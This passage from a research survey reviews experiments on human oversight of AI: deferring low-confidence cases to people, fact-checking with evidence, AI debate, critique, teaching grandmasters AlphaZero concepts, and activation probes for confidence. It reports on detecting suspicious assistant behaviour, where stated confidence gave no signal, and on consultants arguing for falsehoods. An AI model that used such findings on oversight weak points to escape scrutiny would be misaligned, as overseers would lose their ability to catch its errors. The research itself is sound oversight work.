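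No group saw the two answers without explanations, so the explanations may not have helped. The experiments with prediction sets showed that a short list of answers can help by itself.

In a second method, the model split each question into parts and sent people the parts where its confidence was low. The method got none of the 17 deception items in the low-confidence test set right. The parts covered the surface topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

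All these results come from one small model and people without specialist knowledge. The far stronger models that existed by late 2026 would probably make even fewer errors that laypeople could correct on items like these, though experts might still find some.

### A confidence score combined with evidence

Deferral worked better in a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models, which careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

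The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. When people took over the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The table shows why this worked better than deferral in Xu and colleagues' study.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence cases | 280 of 1,918 | 122 of 952 |
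| AI's accuracy on them | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People's accuracy on them | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| AI's accuracy overall | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Best accuracy with unaided deferral | 89.3% | 69.3% |

The fact-checker was stronger overall than GPT-5-mini was on its tasks, but the fact-checker's lead over people was smaller. More importantly, people stayed fairly accurate on the sentences where it did poorly. As the theory predicts, deferring some cases to people beat using the AI alone, even though the AI was better on average, because people did better than the AI on those cases.

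For those 280 sentences, Jain and colleagues next compared nine kinds of help with no help, using about 70 people for each. Individual accuracy was 69.3% without help. Only search results with quotations the AI had selected, shown without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%.

This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. It did not lower accuracy on sentences the AI had misjudged, which went from 61.5% to 64.0%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached up to 86% on the sentences the AI got right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people on those it got wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to overreliance.

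The score was useful for choosing which sentences to hand over but not for display. This makes sense because the sentences handed over all had low scores, which could do little to distinguish among them. The quotations, like the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, helped people check the AI's verdict but didn't show how the AI had reached it.

In a further round, people with this evidence scored 84.5% on the 280 sentences by majority vote, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, since earlier participants could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1% in the first, and deferring to unaided people brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped, and accuracy fell when people saw the AI's full output and its confidence. The researchers chose the 62%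 cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the rule might do less well on new ones.

### Arguments that an opponent can challenge

A person who cannot find the flaw in an explanation may still recognise it when someone points it out. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 on this principle. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right half the time.

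*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

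Debate also left people with better-calibrated confidence. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because few people would use an adviser that is wrong half of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If they responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, they would be right more often with it than with debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate protects people from bad advice but gives up some of the benefit of good advice, much as ChatGPT's two-sided arguments did in Si and colleagues' experiment.

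*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study on less familiar subjects. It recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half began with a false belief about the general topic. People chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a group that read a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started from different levels and each had fewer than 100 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

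People's confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. In the pooled debate and deliberation data, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for judgments made with at least 75% confidence. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy. A deferral rule could use people's confidence as a signal.

But none of these debate results shows complementarity. Three of the models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. People scored far lower even with the help of a debate. Recruiting people with false beliefs lowered the human scores, but the comparison shows how much a method can improve human judgment without making it useful to a stronger AI.

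Jain and colleagues tried a one-round version of debate, which neither helped nor hurt. It showed people twice as much text as the next-longest kind of help, and many may have ignored it. Their model also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

Critiquing an answer is easier than judging a debate because there is only one answer to examine. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were less accurate than the AI when they answered exam questions themselves, but more accurate than it when they critiqued its answers. On Chinese university entrance questions in mathematics, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.1%, and people critiquing its answers scored 53.1%. When people judged critiques of the answers, they scored 56.3%. This looks like complementarity, and it fits the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. However, the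 model was wrong more than half of the time, so people had many errors to find. Jain and colleagues cite less encouraging work on CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

When an AI is far better than any person at a task, its internals may contain knowledge no person has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

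They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a position. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a weaker line from the same position. They then searched for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and weaker lines. The resulting direction marks something that is more present, at each step, in the plan AlphaZero chose. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that seemed to avoid something.

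Many such directions represent concepts that are useless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept and kept the concepts that helped it with new positions, which removed 97.6%. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in AlphaZero's games could not reconstruct them better than patterns in human games could.

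Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new ones. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice possible.

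The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by one to five puzzles. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

This is a promising use of interpretability that a confidence score could not replace, since a score contains no ideas about chess. The evidence is still slight. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games, so its participants may just have learned to look for odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players of this level are less prone to it. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, selected using interpretability, and received no explanation in words. The lessons also did not create a complementary team, because a slightly better grandmaster is still much weaker than AlphaZero.

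### Reading confidence from a model's activations

Researchers can also study a model's internals to obtain a better confidence score. A probe is a simple statistical model that they train on a network's activations, using past answers that they know to be right or wrong. In a common form, it estimates the chance that an answer is right as

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations and w and b are weights learned from the past answers. The person who receives the estimate sees an ordinary percentage.

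Probes often estimate a model's chance of being right better than the model's stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 points for stated confidence and 4.4 points for a probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains it tested, and that activations from after the model had solved a problem mostly gave better-calibrated estimates than activations from before.

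A model's activations seem to contain information about whether its answers are right even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted a model only for answers and found a single direction in its activations that correlated at 0.80 with how often it got each question right. If right and wrong answers are normally distributed along this direction with equal spread, their separation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91.

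For deferral, separating right answers from wrong ones matters more than calibration. If a model states 93% confidence but is right 70% of the time, developers with enough past cases can correct the figure without examining the model's internals. A probe adds something if it separates right from wrong answers better, or if it stays accurate on new kinds of questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) provides some evidence for the second benefit, since its probe remained well calibrated on held-out sets of questions. However, the probe was poor at picking the right answer from several candidates, so it could warn a person about an answer without supplying a better one. The researchers also used the probe's scores to retrain the model to state its confidence more accurately, so that users would not need the probe.

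Xu and colleagues suggest using probes to detect when a model is confidently wrong. Their deception tasks would be a demanding test of this approach, because the model's stated confidence on those tasks contained no useful signal to recalibrate.

A developer can use a probe to read a model's confidence without being able to say what that confidence consists of. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) looked for interpretable features related to correctness in GPT-2, a small early language model. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label. No single feature explained as much as 6% of the variation in whether answers were right, while probes explained more than 35%. The signal was spread over many features.

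Understanding a model's representations may not be enough to fix its mistakes, either. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested four methods on 400 medical cases in which language models had to identify patients needing urgent care. The methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect. A probe that only raises an alarm could still be useful if a doctor then examines the patient.

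No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions of human overseers given a tool that reads a model's internals with those of people shown an ordinary confidence score. The closest studies vary how people see uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marking it on the relations between statements made people click fewer links and search the web less. Sun reports that people in the fact-checking experiment were equally confident in their decisions with or without explanations of uncertainty, at about 5.7 or 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

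These results give reason to doubt that a more accurate signal is enough to improve oversight. An experiment could test this by keeping the AI's answers fixed and showing one group the AI's recalibrated stated confidence, a second group a probe's score, and a third group the probe's score with a description of the internal features behind it. If people made better decisions with the probe's score than with the stated confidence, and the description didn't help further, interpretability would be useful to the people who build the score but unnecessary for those who read it.
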